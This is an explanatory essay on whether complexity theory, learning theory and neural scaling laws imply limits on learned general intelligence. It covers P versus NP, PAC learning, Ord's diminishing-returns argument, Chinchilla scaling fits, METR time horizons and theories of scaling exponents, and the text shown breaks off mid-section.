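# What complexity theory can and cannot say about limits on learned general intelligence

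## What do complexity theory and learning theory measure?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. It grew out of work in the 1930s by Alan Turing and others on which problems a machine can solve at all, and it took its present form in the early 1970s. Computational learning theory, which dates largely from Leslie Valiant's work of 1984, studies how many examples a machine needs before it can reliably predict new ones. Both fields contain proofs that certain tasks cannot be done without large amounts of some resource, such as time or data. Some writers use those proofs to argue that machines will never reach general intelligence through training, or that an AI system could not keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. Others appeal to scaling laws, which are fitted curves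 relating a model's error to the resources used to train it.

Learned general intelligence here means a system that acquires its abilities from data or experience and performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Because the standard is human performance, a system can meet it without solving problems that people can't solve either. Runaway capability means growth in AI ability that accelerates because AI improves AI. Progress that speeds up only because companies buy more chips does not count. Neither term has a mathematical definition, which is much of the reason theorems are hard to apply to them.

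### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions of the same form, and an instance is one question from the family. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the problem "Is this number prime?" Complexity theorists rate the difficulty of problems rather than instances, because a single instance has a fixed answer that some very short program could print. They measure how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, usually written n. This size may be the input's length in bits or a looser count, such as the number of cities on a route.

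The main dividing line runs between polynomial growth, where the number of steps is at most n raised to some fixed power, and exponential growth, where n sits in the exponent. At small sizes the two can look alike, but they soon part company:

| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
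| 100 | 1 million | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little when running time grows exponentially. A computer a thousand times faster lets the n³ method handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but it raises the largest n the 2ⁿ method can handle by only about ten.

By convention, a problem is tractable if some method solves it with resources that grow at most polynomially with the size of the input. This convention has odd consequences in extreme cases. Scott Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017) concedes that a method taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at any practical size. People defend the convention partly because most of the polynomial methods they care about have small exponents in practice. They also defend it because a polynomial method that calls another polynomial method as a subroutine is still polynomial, so the classification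 hardly depends on the details of the machine.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300, and there are far too many sets to try.

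A reduction is a fast translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Suppose someone wants to find 300 users of whom no two are friends. Swapping "friend" and "stranger" throughout the network turns this into Fortnow's task, so a fast method for finding groups of friends would also find groups of strangers. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that 3SAT is NP-complete, and researchers have since proved the same of thousands of other problems. A polynomial method for any NP-complete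 problem would yield polynomial methods for all of them.

Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most researchers expect that none exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column on 3 December 2026 that the question remained open. Any claim that an NP-complete problem is intractable therefore depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP.

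### Bounds, and the inputs they cover

Proving an upper bound requires only one method that works. Long multiplication, for instance, shows that about n² steps are enough to multiply two n-digit numbers. A lower bound is much harder to prove because it must cover every method of some stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A recent result shows both the power and the limits of lower bounds. The permanent of an n × n table of numbers is calculated by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for all possible choices. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checked proofs that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic's lower bound on the size of the circuit is 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3),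 which eventually outgrows every polynomial. The best known upper bound is about 2ⁿ, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), so the size of the smallest circuit could lie anywhere in a very wide range. The lower bound also applies only to circuits that add and multiply numbers. Ordinary computers manipulate individual bits, which may be a more powerful way to compute, so the proof does not settle P versus NP.

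Researchers sometimes assume a lower bound they cannot prove, and the assumption can turn out to be false. For years many results in the field rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT requires time fully exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. 3SAT remains NP-complete and still has no known polynomial-time algorithm. The discovery also did not make formulas easier to solve in practice. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

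All of these bounds concern the worst case, meaning that they count the steps needed on the hardest instance of each input size. A problem can be hard in this sense even though nearly all of its instances are easy. Average-case hardness is a stronger property. It means that no efficient method succeeds on typical instances from a stated distribution, and it depends heavily on which distribution is chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a random number is often trivial, yet no one knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two large random primes. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, since a cipher that resisted attack only for a few keys would be useless. P ≠ NP would guarantee only worst-case hardness. Fortnow explains in a post on Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks work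 well on the instances that people care about.

### Learning from examples

Valiant's framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, defines learning from data with similar precision. A bank, for example, may want to predict which borrowers will default. Borrowers come from some distribution, and an unknown rule determines who defaults. The learner is a procedure that takes m past borrowers, drawn independently from that distribution, along with their outcomes, and returns its own rule. The error tolerance ε is the largest share of future borrowers that the returned rule may get wrong. The permitted chance that an unlucky sample leads to a rule that exceeds this tolerance is δ, and the confidence level is 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs to meet both the error and confidence targets.

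Suppose that the true rule is one of N candidates, and that the learner returns any candidate that fits all the examples. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out Valiant's basic result, that this many examples are enough:

m = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

A candidate with error above ε has a chance below 1 − ε of getting one random example right, and so a chance below (1 − ε)ᵐ of getting all m right. There are at most N such candidates, so the chance that any of them gets all m right is less than N(1 − ε)ᵐ. Requiring N(1 − ε)ᵐ to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

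Because N appears inside a logarithm, the learner can choose among an enormous number of rules with a modest number of examples. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 7,400 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. But the learner cannot consider every conceivable rule on equal terms. It needs an inductive bias, meaning the preferences by which it chooses among rules that fit the data equally well, and here the list of candidates provides that bias.

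Aaronson discusses several drawbacks of the basic result. It applies only to finite lists of rules, although an extension covers rules with continuous settings. It also gives no method for finding a rule that fits, and the search may be intractable even with plentiful data. Under the usual assumptions of cryptography, a modest sample is enough to determine some rules that no polynomial-time learner can find. Data and computation therefore need separate bounds. Aaronson considers the most serious drawback to be the requirement that the test cases come from the same distribution as the examples. This requirement fits a student studying last year's exam papers much better than it fits Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any that physicists had observed. General intelligence presumably includes some ability to make predictions of that kind, for which the framework offers no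 comparable theory.

### Five different claims about what machines cannot do

Sceptics about AI use these ideas in different arguments that are easy to confuse. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) classifies the arguments by the type of limit each invokes. The paper concerns language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, and its benchmark is human-level language generation. Guerzhoy admits that this is hard to define; one option is text that even experts cannot tell from a person's in conversation. Guerzhoy also distinguishes the claim that a task is impossible, which requires a proof, from the claim that it may be impossible, which is a conjecture.

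The strongest claim is that the task is uncomputable, meaning that no program could perform it in any amount of time. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued along these lines from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Establishing the claim would require showing that people reliably do something no program can do. Observing people is not enough, because a program could reproduce any finite record of their behaviour from a lookup table.

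A task might instead be computable but intractable. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out what a new event leaves unchanged. The general frame problem is intractable. But people do not always solve it exactly either, so Guerzhoy reads Fodor as saying only that human-level language may be intractable. A convincing case would need a lower bound for the task people actually perform, mistakes included, in the situations they meet, and worst-case hardness for an idealised version does not provide one.

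Guerzhoy raises a further difficulty for the claim that no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language. Evolution did produce them, so if the claim is true, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. These may not be the only options, because growth rates place no limit on a single case of fixed size, and evolution had billions of years. Even so, the example of evolution makes it awkward to assume intractability by default.

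Someone who claims that the task is unlearnable from feasible amounts of data accepts that a fast program for it exists, but denies that training will find one. A single system that learns the task is enough to refute this claim. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that the model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and predicted that the problem was beyond any model with only text to learn from. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about learnability, and notes that GPT-3, the next model in the series, succeeded. To prove such a claim in general, one would have to specify the distribution of examples, the type of learner and the amount of data, and then show that every such learner fails. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a proof of this type in 2024, which Guerzhoy disputes.

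Claims about representation concern what a network could compute with some setting of its internal weights, regardless of how it acquired them. Clean proofs exist, but for simple systems. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers, because the numbers can be too long for its window. Guerzhoy reads the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" as resting on an analogy with n-gram models. The analogy is the weak point, because a sceptic needs a proof about the networks now in use. Large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so Guerzhoy finds that many complaints about what models lack, such as an internal model of the world, are better read as claims about what they can learn.

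Finally, some critics hold that the task is not a matter of computation at all. Bender and Koller argued that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". No benchmark score could settle this, because the disagreement is about what meaning is and would have to be argued philosophically. Their claim could be true even of a system that performs most cognitive tasks as well as people do. It counts against learned general intelligence only if a system without meaning in this sense would fail at some identifiable task, which can be tested.

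## Do scaling curves show that general intelligence is intractable?

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the resources needed to learn general intelligence, but a sceptic can point to measurements. Since 2020, researchers have published curves showing that the errors of language models fall smoothly but slowly as developers spend more on training. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the clearest argument from these curves in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought.

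### The argument from diminishing returns

Ord starts with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The chart plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the model. The points lie close to a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take such exponential growth as a sign that a problem is intractable, Ord writes, "or at least is intractable to the approach you are using". It is typical of brute-force search. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT series, where the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much training compute.

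The rest of the case rests on loss, the standard measure of a language model's errors. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models over a wide range of sizes and found that loss L fell as a power of compute C:

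L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant, and the power, 0.050, is the scaling exponent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as 1/L, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The exponents for data and for parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) were 0.095 and 0.076. Halving the loss therefore takes about 1,500 times the data or 9,000 times the parameters, even when no other resource is limited. Ord grants that a 20th power is still polynomial. But the polynomial methods that computer scientists use rarely involve powers above 3, and he doubts that many of them would call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this steeply.

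Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues had warned about growing compute demands before large language models became famous. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), they drew on 1,058 papers about image recognition, translation and other tasks. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, they estimated that compute grew as the 9th power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from the 7th power to about the 14th. They projected that cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay that, and concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or give way to other methods. But an exponential curve fitted their data roughly as well as the power law, and it put the cost of the same improvement at $10¹⁹, a hundred million times more. The data are therefore a poor guide to whether compute will grow as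 a power law or exponentially.

In the most recent version, the physicists Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) compare language models with numerical simulation in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. A typical grid method has an exponent of about 2, so halving its error takes only 1.4 times as many grid points. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, have an exponent of about 1/2 and need four times as many samples, which is already poor by the standards of the field. With an exponent of 0.1, at the upper end of the range the physicists take for language models, halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources. Coveney and Succi had made this calculation in a 2025 paper about the "wall" confronting language models. They said that the energy needed to keep improving the models was unsustainable, but not that the models had hit a wall in the strict sense,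 which would mean that more data made them worse.

Ord does not conclude that general intelligence is out of reach. He thinks AI progress has been impressive over time but poor per unit of resources. On his account, the early enthusiasts for scaling saw how much spending could grow. A large company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the run could be a bargain if the result replaced much of human labour. Financial returns may also rise much faster than technical measures of quality. And humans learn without an internet's worth of text, which is evidence that some other way of learning has far better returns.

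### Subtracting what no model could predict

A loss of zero is the wrong target for a language model because parts of ordinary text are unpredictable, such as the name an author picks for a character in the first line of a story. Similarly, a model that predicts the flips of a fair coin can do no better than give each side a probability of one half. Its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and more compute cannot lower it. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no term for this unpredictable part, although they did note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

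Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put the missing term in. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they describe a model called Chinchilla, and people call their formula the Chinchilla scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that increasing either cannot remove. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and the split between N and D that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute keeps the last two terms in a fixed ratio. Halving the reducible loss therefore means halving both terms. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that takes 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times the parameters and 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times the data, or about 91 times the compute. By comparison, the earlier formula gave a million times the compute for halving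 the whole loss.

The constants may be inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the original data from the position and colour of each dot in a chart from Hoffmann's paper, and found that the published formula did not fit them. The optimisation software had stopped too early, and rounding a constant from 0.2849 to 0.28 had worsened the fit. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. Another fit, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), uses a different collection of web text.

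| Fit | α | β | Floor E | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 | 91 times |
| The same, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 1.69 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 1.82 | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 1.87 | 51 times |

A range of 50 to 90 is therefore a fair summary. The formula is only approximate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that giving each model size its own curve cuts the mean squared error to about a sixth. But when it replaced the formula with a neural network fitted to the same data, the lowest achievable loss at each level of compute was much the same.

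The million and the 90 are less contradictory than they look. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published compute exponents. Nearly every study finds about 0.05 if it fits a plain power law with no floor, and so does the Chinchilla data. The larger exponents apply only to reducible loss. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) likewise starts from the Chinchilla results, allows for the smaller models and different accounting used in 2020, and arrives at roughly the 2020 figure. Simple algebra accounts for much of the gap. If reducible loss falls with exponent κ, total loss falls at each point with an effective exponent of

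κ × (L − E)/L

The published Chinchilla constants give κ ≈ 0.154. When a third of the loss is reducible, the effective exponent is 0.05.

This also explains a bend in the Chinchilla paper's scaling curve that Ord reads as bad news. The paper plots the best loss achieved at each level of compute, on axes where a power law would be a straight line. Ord infers from the bend that the resources required grow faster than any polynomial. This is true on his measure, 1/L, because as the loss approaches its floor, E, the effective exponent shrinks towards zero and the compute needed for a further fixed improvement goes to infinity. But even an ideal learner would show the same bend, because the floor comes from randomness in the data that no learner can predict. If progress is measured by L − E instead, the formula has no bend, and the compute required grows as a fixed power of 1/(L − E), about the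 6th.

Succi and colleagues call the floor a "pedestal" and argue that subtracting it doesn't help. They calculate that if the floor is even 1% of the smallest system's loss, the effective exponent falls towards zero once the dataset passes about a million items. Their algebra is correct, but it again concerns total loss. With the unrounded published constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and training has a predicted loss of 1.92, of which 1.69 is floor. The other 0.23 is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know what the model has failed to learn.

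Their worry about compute is more substantial than their reply. Cutting the reducible loss to an eighth takes between 120,000 and 750,000 times the compute. The floor, which is the loss the formula treats as irreducible, has also been extrapolated rather than observed. Besiroglu's fit leaves only 0.16 of reducible loss at Chinchilla's scale, and the floor alone has a standard error of 0.03. Some of that floor may be structure that these networks cannot learn but a better learner could.

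The factor of 70 in compute in Ord's example of the GPT models is about what it takes to halve the reducible loss once. The match is loose because OpenAI did not divide its compute between parameters and data in the Chinchilla proportions for GPT-2 or GPT-3, but it suggests that one halving is enough for people to notice a leap.

### From rising cost to intractability

In complexity theory, whether a problem is intractable depends on how the resources needed to solve it grow with the input size n. A scaling curve instead holds the task fixed (predicting the next token in a certain kind of text) and describes how the resources needed grow as error shrinks. Neither of its axes corresponds to n. Learning theory does relate resources to accuracy, so it would suit Ord's argument better. But a PAC learner counts as efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the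 error it may make, and power-law growth meets that kind of standard whatever its exponent.

The standard for general intelligence is human performance, and people make plenty of mistakes, so errors don't have to shrink without limit. A method that can reach this standard at all can do so with finite resources. We could use the scaling curves to calculate those resources if we knew which loss corresponds to human performance across most tasks, but no one knows this, and it can't be inferred from the scaling laws.

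A larger gap in the argument is that intractability requires a lower bound on the compute a task needs, while scaling curves give only upper bounds. A scaling curve records what one family of methods achieved with given resources. If a network reaches a certain loss with a certain amount of compute, then that much compute is enough, but another method might need less. No amount of data about existing methods can rule that out.

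Estimating π shows how misleading the inference can be. A formula that John Machin found in 1706 gives ten digits after a few dozen steps of arithmetic. Another method is to throw darts at random at a square with a circle inside it and measure the share that land in the circle. The error of this Monte Carlo method shrinks with the square root of the number of darts (an exponent of 1/2), so each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many darts, and ten digits take roughly 10²⁰. Someone who knew only the dart method would see the number of darts grow exponentially with the number of digits, and might well suspect that computing π was intractable.

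In a similar case from machine learning, Thompson and colleagues simulated a problem in which 10 of 1,000 possible factors determined the outcome. A learner that already knew which 10 mattered needed 15 observations. One that considered all 1,000 equally needed 1,500 to do as well, and adding a penalty for using many factors reduced this to 175. The task was the same each time, so a scaling curve for any one of these learners would have reflected the learner as much as the task. Thompson's team also saw considerable room for improvement in real systems. From a theoretical analysis, they estimated that compute for flexible models like neural networks must grow at least as the 4th power of performance, while the observed growth was as the 9th power.

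Ord replies that algorithmic progress has so far changed only the constant factor. If researchers cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the curve shifts but keeps its shape, much as an exponential-time algorithm remains exponential after someone makes it three times faster. That may be true of most improvements, but the Chinchilla work is an exception. Kaplan's team had recommended spending extra compute mostly on larger models, with data growing only as C^0.27. Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow together. With Besiroglu's constants, a developer who followed Kaplan's advice would eventually train on too little data, and halving the part of the loss due to limited data would then take about 1,100 times the compute instead of 49. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at large scale the saving from switching from Kaplan's recipe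 to Hoffmann's grows approximately as a power of compute. So a change in how developers divided their compute, with no new type of network, improved the exponent. The section "Why does error fall so slowly, and could a better method change that?" discusses how much more such changes could improve it.

Ord is right that polynomial growth can still be impractical. If the compute a problem requires grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, the problem is tractable by definition, but doubling the accuracy more than once or twice is hopeless in practice. On the AIME line, the growth really is exponential, but accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the line must end. If every tenfold increase in compute added 20 points, going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times the compute, which is large but less than three times the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In both cases, the type of growth doesn't settle whether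 the target accuracy is feasible.

### Loss, test scores and task length

Returns to compute can look terrible or excellent depending on how one measures the output. In the example where loss falls from 6 to 3 at a million times the compute, the model goes from being as uncertain as if it were choosing among e⁶ ≈ 403 equally likely tokens to as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 20. Loss halves, while the number of equally likely tokens falls by a factor of 20. Neither measure is more correct, since each is a simple function of the other, and neither measures how useful the model is.

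Test scores bring a different distortion. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the underlying formula, which implies that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

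1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. Suppose for simplicity that β is 1, and that a test consists entirely of tasks that take a person one hour. As the horizon doubles again and again, the score changes as follows:

| Horizon | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one-hour tasks | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

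The model improves at a constant rate on one scale, but on the other it improves quickly and then seems to stall. A critic who looked only at the last three columns would report diminishing returns.

The horizons of real models have grown exponentially. METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks to its collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a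 year.

Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms were making each unit of compute three times as effective each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. If the horizon grows tenfold while effective compute grows twelvefold, the horizon scales as effective compute to the power of about 0.93. At the slower pace of the original chart, the power is about 0.48. These figures are rough because the estimates cover different periods and better training on long tasks surely accounts for some of the growth, but even 0.48 is far above 0.05. Anyone who took task length as the natural measure of ability would have had little reason to suspect that the problem was intractable.

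Task length is also an imperfect measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An exponential trend in task length may therefore include periods when the measured horizon grew but ability barely changed. The horizons themselves are also less certain than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people,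 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The bigger concern is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check automatically, which makes them the easiest tasks for developers to train a model on by trial and error. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

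Real work also seems to be harder than test tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures on how OpenAI's own researchers use AI agents. Drawing on those figures, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the internal data with projections on METR's scale, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The projected lengths are 33 times those measured by OpenAI and 41 times those measured by Google. Naam adds that the length OpenAI measured grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied, though four months is a short period from which to infer a trend. If the internal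 measure is closer to what people mean by general intelligence, the returns are worse than METR's chart suggests, but no one has yet worked out by how much.

### What progress costs under current methods

The sceptics' evidence does support the claim that reducing loss with current methods is expensive. Each further halving of reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the effective compute of the one before. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the rate Ord cites, a halving takes a little under two years. If training runs stopped getting larger and only algorithms improved, at threefold a year, a halving would take about four years.

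Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses this kind of calculation to argue that scaling can remain affordable only if chips, software and training methods keep becoming more efficient. The compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of operations, but developers pay for the electricity, hardware and time needed to carry them out. Lu cites two precedents: the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. The second figure is for using a finished model, so it gives little reason to expect that training a better one will become cheaper.

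A slowdown in spending on compute could delay AI progress by years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of tasks AI can complete as a product of training compute and better algorithms, and assume that finding better algorithms also takes compute. In their model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute, so task length grows exponentially only as long as compute does. They then apply OpenAI's projection of its own future compute, which grows more slowly than in the past. Under that projection, models that can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they would if the old trend continued. The researchers assume that AI cannot improve its own software fast enough to make up for scarce hardware, an assumption discussed in "Could computational hardness stop AI from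 rapidly improving itself?"

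## Why does error fall so slowly, and could a better method change that?

Reducing a language model's loss takes large increases in scale because the scaling exponent is small. If the small exponent comes from the task itself, every learner will need similar increases. If it comes from the training text, the network or the training procedure, someone may find a way around it. Theorists have proposed explanations of each type.

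### Smoothness and dimension

The classical explanation comes from statistics. Suppose a learner must estimate an unknown function of d variables, such as the price of a house given d facts about it, from n noisy examples, assuming only that the function is smooth. Smoothness s means roughly that the function has s well-behaved derivatives, so a simple polynomial matches it across a short distance h with an error of about h^s.

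The learner can divide the space of inputs into cubes of side h and fit a polynomial in each. The mismatch between polynomial and function then adds about h^(2s) to the squared error. Noise adds more. Each cube holds about n × h^d examples, and averaging over them leaves a squared error of about 1/(n × h^d). Smaller cubes reduce the mismatch but hold fewer examples, so the best size makes the two errors equal. Solving h^(2s) = 1/(n × h^d) gives h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and therefore

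squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can beat this rate across the whole class of smooth functions. This is because a smooth function can have a small bump of height h^s in every cube, each pointing up or down at random. At this cube size the noise hides the bumps, so any method has to guess the direction of many of them. Statisticians call the rate minimax because it is the best guarantee any method can give for the worst function in the class.

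With s = 2 and d = 4, the exponent is 4/8, or 0.5, so halving the squared error takes 4 times as many examples. If d rises to 100, the exponent is 4/104, or about 0.038, and halving the squared error takes 2²⁶ times as many, or about 67 million.

Learning from photographs is possible, even though a million-pixel photograph has far more than 100 dimensions, because real data fill very little of the space. For example, each photograph of one chair in an empty room is a list of a million numbers, but six numbers (the camera's position and orientation) determine nearly all of them. The photographs therefore lie near a six-dimensional surface, and six is their intrinsic dimension. Most of the cubes are empty, and the learner needs examples only for the rest, so the rate is about what it would be with d = 6. For s = 2 the exponent is then 0.4, and halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples.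 Extra smoothness also helps. By this formula, a function with s = 50 in 100 dimensions is as easy to learn as one with s = 2 in four.

The minimax rate is a lower bound for a class of functions that the statistician chose. A small measured exponent could mean that the data have a high intrinsic dimension, but it could equally mean that the method exploits only smoothness when the task has other structure it could use. It is unclear whether intrinsic dimension even applies to language, since text is a sequence of discrete tokens and, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* notes, such sequences form no obvious surface.

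### Rare skills and distant words

The most common account of scaling in language models starts from how unevenly patterns occur in text. Suppose the k-th most common pattern occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model learns each pattern after it has appeared a fixed number of times. After n examples, the model has learned about the first n^(1/(1+a)) patterns, and the rest make up a share of the text proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)). If a is 0.1, this share falls as n^(−1/11), so halving the remaining errors takes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as much text. In this account, progress is slow because the remaining patterns are rare, even though no single pattern is hard to learn.

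In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned an account of this family into a prediction with no adjustable parameters. The connection between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). Random noise in a sample of P tokens is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect connections only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). They also measured how uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context. It approaches its floor as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens the model can use. Reducible loss should therefore fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

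For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. When networks were trained from scratch on different amounts of each text, the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. Halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

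The test covers distances of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas current models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever connections it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that shallow networks don't do this and have much worse exponents. But they also cite an artificial language with a nested structure on which convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector at every position, improved faster than the theory allows. They conclude that some undiscovered type of network might have a larger exponent on real text as well. So even on this account, the exponent depends on both the text and the family of methods used to learn it.

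### Power laws that the data do not contain

Two sets of experiments from early 2026 show that loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, published in January by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, used a graph of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links placed at random. The researchers generated walks that step from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained a small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) to predict the next point. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one. The best exponential curves had about 7 times the squared error of the power-law curves when the number of parameters varied, and 24 times when the amount of data varied.

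The researchers then made the sequences more like English in stages:

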